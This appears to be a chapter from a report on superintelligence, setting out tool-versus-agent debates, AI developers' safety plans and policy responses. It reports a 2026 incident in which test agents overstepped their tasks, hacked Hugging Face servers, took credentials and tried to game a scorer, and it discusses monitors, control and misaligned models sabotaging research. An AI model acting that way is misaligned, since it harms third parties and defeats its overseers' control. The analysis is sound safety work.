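Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for superintelligent tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI research to produce a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One service might design a protein, another might check the design for toxicity, and a third might develop new services. In his view, these services together could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including improving AI, without any single system having the goal of controlling the world.

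Drexler thought people could get what they wanted without building an agent with broad, long-term goals, and could use superhuman services to defend against anyone who did build one. For example, several systems could propose plans, others could look for flaws, and a person could choose a plan. He argued that collusion would be hard if the systems had different training and knowledge and were given opposing tasks.

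In Drexler's account, a tool can take many steps by itself as long as its goals are limited to the task, so a coding agent that stops when the program works is still a service. Whether a far more capable system would remain a tool depends largely on whether training can produce goals that limited.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted to remove goals more thoroughly. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If someone writes that a drug is safe, the possible explanations should include both that the drug is safe and that the writer is selling it. The system is meant to have no preference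 about what people do with the answer.

Bengio and his colleagues also proposed using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If an agent took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. A limit of one in a million per action would reduce that to 0.1%, but it would also block many harmless actions unless the estimates were extremely accurate.

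The proposal's weakness is that someone could easily turn a good enough Scientist AI into an agent by supplying a goal, even if Bengio's design ensured that the system had none of its own. For example, they could ask which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically.

### Why agents might win

Owners would have good reasons to turn a tool into an agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will be less economically valuable and less intelligent than agents. The economic argument is mostly about speed. An agent finishes a job of 100 three-second steps in five minutes, but the same job takes an hour and 45 minutes if a person spends a minute approving each step. A company that requires such approval will find it hard to compete with one that doesn't.

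Gwern argues that an agent would be more intelligent than a tool because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at some dose between 1 and 1,000 units. A system that chooses each test can halve the range every time and find the exact dose in ten tests, while one that learns from tests at random doses would need about 1,500 on average. A tool could get most of this advantage by recommending the next test to a human scientist. If each test takes a week, waiting a minute for approval adds very little delay.

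Arguably, the intelligence in today's systems also comes mainly from learning to predict huge amounts of fixed data, and agency is a fairly small addition. If that is right, a tool wouldn't have to be much less intelligent than an agent. Gwern's economic argument would still apply, and it has held up well so far, since the leading companies all sell agents. But it implies that people will build agents for profitable tasks, which Drexler could largely accept. It doesn't show that those agents will have goals beyond their tasks.

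*Tools want to become agents* makes another argument, which doesn't rely on competition. It describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources the owner has. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most useful, so the best plan may well involve letting it act. The owner can refuse, but only by turning down what looks like the best advice.

The distinction between limited and unlimited goals is less reassuring because instrumental convergence applies to modest tasks too. A deadline limits how long an agent has reason to seek extra resources, but it doesn't remove the reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sought far more access than their tasks allowed.

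### The Hugging Face incident

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using a particular flaw in a particular program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that no other method counted. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

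Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful information about the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories.

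The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasized the search for solutions more. METR admitted that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it hadn't checked the classifications carefully.

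The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

### Emerging goals or a security failure

Some of this behaviour looks like the start of broader goals. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 66 showed interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any purpose. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever might help "the collective". It also found that probing beyond permitted limits became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved.

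However, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. This is hard to square with instrumental convergence, which predicts self-preservation. It makes more sense if the agents had adopted the group's aim of beating the scorer, because losing one copy could help the rest. But some volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chances, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, so the behaviour may have been a misplaced habit of teamwork.

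The other reading is that OpenAI ran a hacking test with poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several warnings. In late May, staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and in late June, responders decided they didn't need to stop a test in which agents were misusing the network. OpenAI says its existing monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests, and it has since extended them. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped investigate the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

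In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. That result is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to break out. But a reduction of that size would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and in the real attack, hundreds of agents joined after one found a way in.

The two readings are compatible. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better security could have contained the agents, but poor security doesn't explain why they continued the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

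The incident also counts against a simple version of Drexler's proposal, because giving the agents narrow tasks and separate workspaces didn't keep them narrow or separate. It is a weaker objection to his full proposal, because Drexler wanted systems that differed from one another and about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model.

This case can't show whether a superintelligence would have goals of its own. OpenAI set these systems up as agents, so their behaviour isn't evidence that a system built only to answer questions would start acting on its own. The agents' known motives concerned one test, and at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched used the board, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

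Even the evidence about these agents is uncertain. METR had too many records for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught any.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate which motives caused the worst ones and how those motives arose. A useful experiment would be to give similar agents impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the network and convince some of them that nobody will score the result. If those agents stopped looking for passwords, the behaviour is probably an attempt to score well, but if they continued, it would be much harder to call them tools.

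## What AI developers' safety plans assume about superintelligence

The leading AI developers expect progress to go beyond a slightly better chatbot. Google DeepMind sees no ceiling at human level, and OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. But their safety plans share an assumption with the incremental view: superintelligence will arrive through a series of systems, each similar enough to the last for developers to learn from the earlier one.

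### From a single moment to a series of systems

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI argues that if AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It says this is why it initially withheld its 2019 language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so companies should release systems step by step and watch what happens, because "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

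Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the step-by-step philosophy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, expecting continuous progress is no reason for a company to be less cautious than OpenAI was in 2019.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to adapt. This is a good reason to want continuous progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be continuous.

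Even if progress is continuous, releasing a system helps only if its failures appear while developers can still correct them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That conclusion is fair for a model OpenAI could switch off and fix, but the gap in testing would matter much more if the first failure were irreversible.

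### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumptions more explicitly. The plan covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The table lists each assumption, how it shapes the plan, and what would follow if it were wrong.

| Assumption | Effect on the plan | If it is wrong |
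|---|---|---|
| AI development stays within the current paradigm | Safety methods fit into current training | If progress stalls, so does the danger, but if a new paradigm takes over, much of the plan no longer applies |
| There is no ceiling at human level | AI helps people supervise AI | Human supervisors might be enough |
| Powerful AI could arrive by 2030, or much later | Developers favour methods they can apply quickly | If there is certainly more time, slower research with stronger guarantees deserves more of the effort |
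| AI research may speed itself up | AI takes on more of the safety work | Developers have longer to prepare |
| Capabilities grow without large jumps | Developers prepare for the next few steps and test as they go | They could face dangerous abilities they haven't prepared for |

The first assumption is broader than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as learning and search that exploit growing amounts of computing power and data. LeCun's planning machine and Byrnes's brain-like AI would arguably both fit this definition. But some of the plan's tools, such as having a model explain its reasoning in words that people can check, might not work on them.

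Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities won't stop at human level, which makes their plan harder to carry out because people can't easily judge work they don't understand. Their main answer is "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people find flaws in an AI's output. For example, two copies of a model could each try to expose flaws in the other's answers while a human judges. If one copy hides a subtle mistake, the other has a reason to point it out. Shah and colleagues think people could supervise a moderately more capable system this way, "even if it would not work with superintelligence".

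Gradual progress in AI would make the plan feasible, because developers wouldn't have to prepare for arbitrarily capable AI all at once. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, there would very likely be a major problem nobody had foreseen.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will be continuous only relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so it could still be very fast in calendar time. On the average estimates from Chan and colleagues described earlier, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take four and a half months, and the ninth about two weeks. At that pace, a month-long safety test would be out of date before it finished, even if each doubling were smooth. This is why Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the safety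 work too.

#### The evidence for continuity

There is good evidence that broad measures of ability can be predicted. In one cited study, researchers predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within about one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from chance-level to over 90% accuracy in one step. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

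Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and four successive models complete each step 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the models complete the whole task about 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90% of the time. A researcher who counted only finished tasks would see the success rate jump from 3% to 90% in two versions, even though the models had improved steadily on the individual steps.

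This is only partly reassuring, because a cyberattack succeeds only if its last step does, and then all the damage comes at once. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that the overall result is often what matters, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them.

#### What Google DeepMind leaves for later

Shah and colleagues explicitly postpone planning for superintelligence. They expect it to have abilities their plan doesn't address, and think safeguards will be easier to design once people know how those abilities will arise.

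Shah and colleagues also postpone dealing with "goal drift", in which a system's goals change after training because it learns so much while running. One reason they give is that AI was still poor at learning new skills on the spot, which the ARC-AGI benchmark tests. That reason is weaker now that AI has improved so quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test. They wanted developers to watch this ability so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible, although a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals can drift.

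### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers turn these assumptions into rules through capability thresholds. A company decides in advance that a certain ability would be dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such policy, in 2023, and counts 11 companies that have followed.

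Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in positions where it could do lasting damage, and for automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would have to gain the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year.

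Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It wants the industry to go further and have each developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard if competitors ignore it. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises the company wouldn't keep.

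OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two main levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Thresholds suit gradual growth because a company has time to prepare as its models approach them. Suppose a model scores 150 on some scale, the danger starts at 160, and the necessary safeguards take six months to build. If scores rise by 15 points a year, the company has eight months, which is enough, but at 30 points a year it has only four, even without a sudden jump. If the next model scores 200, the safeguards may also be the wrong ones, because the company designed them for a system at 160.

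Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't reliably predict this margin in one area and had relied on rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. This explanation is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) gets some margin more simply, by applying safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

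Gradual growth can also make it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold it used at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The current definition doesn't solve this problem. By Anthropic's estimates described earlier, its models were improving either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model is treated as the point of change. If that is a fair measure of progress, the first figure is just short of a doubling and the second is well above it.

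Thresholds are also least developed for misalignment, the risk that matters most to people who expect superintelligence to be a different kind of system. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has exploratory thresholds for misalignment and no explicit rule for how much of this risk is acceptable.

### AI systems that align their successors

People may not be able to supervise a superintelligence directly, so developers hope earlier AI systems will help. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help solve all remaining alignment problems.

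In July 2023 OpenAI started a programme called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. They aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it. OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Leike complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. The team broke up long before it could test the whole plan, so its end is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether the plan would work.

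OpenAI still held the idea in 2025, after the team had ended. It wrote that it believed people could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, though this was "not yet proven". As early evidence, it cited experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's work. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work in AI safety, but they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main aim.

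People align one system, which helps align a slightly more capable one, and so on, in a process AI developers call "bootstrapping". Each step has to be small because each supervisor must be able to recognise bad work by its successor. A good doctoral student can often find a mistake in a professor's proof, but even an honest, hard-working ten-year-old can't.

Taking smaller steps also means more handovers, each of which can fail. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of producing an aligned successor, and nobody can repair a failure later. After ten handovers, the chance that the last system is aligned is about 90%. If developers divide the same progress into 100 steps and each is still 99% safe, the chance falls to about 37%. Smaller steps therefore help only if the risk at each one falls faster than the number of steps rises. The odds would be considerably better if developers could catch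 and fix earlier mistakes.

Bootstrapping also needs systems that are actually aligned. In case alignment fails, Google DeepMind plans to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues point out that these measures can prevent a disaster without making the model do its best to align the next model. A misaligned model could do slightly bad research without anyone noticing. Anthropic has a similar worry about automated research, and recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated much of the evidence about its own safety.

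Developers could test part of the plan by having an old, weak model supervise a much more capable one on problems whose answers people already know. If supervision works across a gap of one generation but fails across three, they would have a rough idea of how large a step is safe. The test would be less informative about a model that behaves well only when people can check its answers.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

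The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before OpenAI had to decide whether to release anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company had also found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

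OpenAI began to require evidence of good behaviour throughout training and said it needed to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework. It isolated risky work more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

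OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the attack, so it was likely to do well on this test.

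A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

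In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in an essay the company published. He wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, but that broader measures were needed too. OpenAI also set a limit on automated research. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

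#### Safety cases

The most important change in principle came on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

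A threshold policy asks whether a model has a dangerous ability. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why the model is safe whatever its abilities. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make:

- The model isn't capable of causing severe harm even if it tries.
- People or other systems would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.
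- Training gave the model the intended goals.
- Researchers understand how the model works well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might soon stop applying. The argument is now hard to make about cyberattacks by OpenAI's best models. The second depends on monitors that can keep up with the model and won't hide its misbehavior. The third is difficult to make because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Shah and colleagues think researchers are still far from being able to make the fourth.

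OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes OpenAI had introduced. OpenAI also trained frontier models without live internet access, required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

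These changes partly return OpenAI to the caution it had associated with a sudden arrival of AGI. It still learns from each system, but now wants to gather more of the evidence before a model has any contact with the outside world.

### Whether the plans would work for a different kind of system

Critics argue that this approach suits better chatbots but would fail for a mind far beyond human ability. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* disputes key assumptions behind OpenAI's 2025 statement. Yudkowsky uses a story about a dragon to make the same objection to any plan that relies on lessons from weaker systems.

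The developers concede much of this. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its methods would control a superintelligence, and OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. They reply that for now they only need methods that work on the next system, which can then help them find methods for the one after. They can't design specific safeguards for abilities nobody understands yet, and if they tried, they could easily spend years on the wrong problem.

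This is a good reply if dangerous changes in behaviour happen as gradually as ability grows. The evidence for continuity mostly concerns test scores, but a model's behaviour could change suddenly while its scores rose smoothly. In the worst case Shlegeris considered, where models start plotting just as they become able to succeed, developers would see a good safety record and a normal increase in ability.

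The plans also depend on developers stopping when they no longer understand what they are building. OpenAI stopped in September 2026 after its monitors detected a model reaching the internet, but it would have had no reason to stop if the model had been able to hide from the monitors.

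## How the expected form of superintelligence changes the urgency of alignment

Developers can learn from each AI system in turn if it differs only slightly from the next, because a flawed system will probably do something alarming but survivable before its successor exists. If one system is a very large leap from the last, the first serious failure may come from a system that nobody can correct, so alignment has to work before anyone has seen it fail. People who expect a leap therefore tend to want alignment solved early, while people who expect gradual improvement are more willing to learn as they go.

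The Hugging Face attack was a survivable warning of this kind. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage even if it were no worse aligned. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Such a warning helps only if developers fix the flaw it exposes before their systems become much more capable.

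### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the argument works. Without more alignment research, the first superintelligent system has a 40% chance of a dangerous flaw. A ten-year research programme would lower that chance by three percentage points a year, to 10%. People may correct the flaw in time if the system arrives through small steps, but they can't if it arrives in one large step. The programme can start now or in five years.

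If p is the chance of a large step and c is the chance of correcting a flaw after small steps, then

share of flaws nobody corrects = p + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points a five-year wait would add to the risk of disaster, depending on how soon the system arrives.

| Chance of a large step | Chance of correction after small steps | Flaws nobody corrects | 3 years left | 10 years left | 15 years left |
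|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 46% | 4.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 4.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 6.3 | 10.5 | 0 |

Waiting to start alignment research loses the most work when superintelligence is more than three but less than 15 years away. The research programme would still finish if there were 15 years left. With three years left, waiting loses all the research, but there was only time for three years of it.

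Early work is more valuable if a leap is more likely, or if companies would fix fewer of the flaws they have time to fix. Someone who thinks a leap is very unlikely but expects companies to fix only half of those flaws has more reason to start early than someone who gives a leap a 40% chance and expects companies to fix 90% of them. Yudkowsky's complaint that companies wouldn't stop to solve every problem even if they had the time is about the second factor, and it would matter just as much if progress were slow.

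The table also assumes that early research is equally useful however the system arrives. People with the qualitative view doubt this, because they think lessons from weak systems may not apply to a vastly superhuman one. If only a tenth of the benefit carried over after a large step, the loss from waiting in the second row, with ten years left, would fall from 6.9 points to 1.5. Expecting a leap can therefore weaken the case for alignment research on today's models and strengthen the case for not building their successors.

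### Slowing down

Amodei thinks developers can learn a great deal from current models, but not fast enough at the present pace. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the second row of the table, extending the time left from three years to five would lower the risk by 2.8 points if research started at once.

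His plan shares the goal of "pacing the frontier" with an open letter of that name and has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

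In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is a short delay now, but it would take up a much larger share of the time between models if AI research sped up as much as Chan and colleagues think possible.

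Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about China. Mowshowitz also wrote that companies had not given the evaluators everything they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

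International coordination looks much harder. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. He is asking for cooperation from a country he also wants to keep behind. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

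OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On this argument, a large enough gap in intelligence is dangerous even if the system is aligned and arrives gradually.

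Enforcing such a limit would require a way to measure the gap. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Models that predict text better are usually more capable, but perplexity doesn't directly show how far a model exceeds people at hacking or persuasion. Because AI abilities are so uneven, a model could stay under an overall limit and still be far beyond humans at something dangerous.

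### Banning superintelligence

If the step to superintelligence is likely to be large and lessons from weaker systems won't carry over, extra time for testing may not help much. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. MIRI has drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI and restrict research that could get around the cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

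A ban has to apply before the system exists, but the definitions of superintelligence describe a finished system. If developers reach it through many small steps, nobody may know which step crosses the line. A cap on computing power is easier to check in advance, though it would also stop some harmless models. Better algorithms would also gradually make the permitted amount of computing power more dangerous. This is a good reason for MIRI to want limits on research too, but governments would find it much harder to police ideas than large data centres.

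Not all supporters of a ban think the danger is imminent. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said in the CBS News report *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that an unrestrained race would probably make humans lose control "in the next few decades". He bases his case for acting now more on how bad and irreversible the outcome would be than on the prospect of a leap in AI next year.

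### Deterring a rival's leap

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as a national security problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps or loses control of the system. Those rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by secretly spoiling training runs or by destroying data centres.

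"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any country that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that countries make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

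This deterrence strategy depends on superintelligence giving its owner an overwhelming advantage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If AI improves gradually and spreads widely, no single project is worth risking a war to stop. If AI leaps to superintelligence within a few weeks and without new hardware, rivals may not notice until it is over. Deterrence would work best if the leap were large but slow enough to detect.

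Deciding when to attack would also be difficult, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this problem has no purely technical solution. They mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. Leaders may be just as reluctant to bomb a data centre. Even if deterrence slowed the race, someone would still have to use the extra time to work out how to align the system.

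### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for a wide range of harms without trying to predict exactly what AI will do. They would put much of the effort into defences outside AI, such as computer security and protection against pandemics, along with measures such as incident reporting. They argue against restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. Such limits, they say, would be hard to enforce as knowledge spread and would leave society dependent on a handful of companies, so one company's mistake could affect everyone. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

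This is a sensible approach when failures are limited and people can learn from them. It is much riskier if a single failure could be permanent. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a system nobody could control, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 5%, because they think ordinary controls can handle AI. Critics who accept the 5% could still share Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of giving one company a monopoly.

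### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee makes sure problems get fixed. Companies are also supposed to prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. There is no common auditor or testing method.

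Despite its title, the accord doesn't rely on any particular idea of superintelligence, and its measures make just as much sense for the systems companies already have. They work best if progress is gradual, since auditors and board committees need time to find problems and get them fixed.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws. Democrats will have a chance to pass some when they take control of Congress in 2027, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) predicts that this will be hard, partly because legislation moves slowly and Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry. If laws take years, a government that waits for clear evidence of a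 leap in AI capability may have very little time to act on it.

### Why gradual change can still be urgent

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control without any sudden leap or any AI plotting to take over. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

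For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, so citizens can no longer pressure it by striking. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to demand a larger share. Each decision to replace a person might save money and seem reasonable. By the time most people objected, they might have too little influence to reverse the process.

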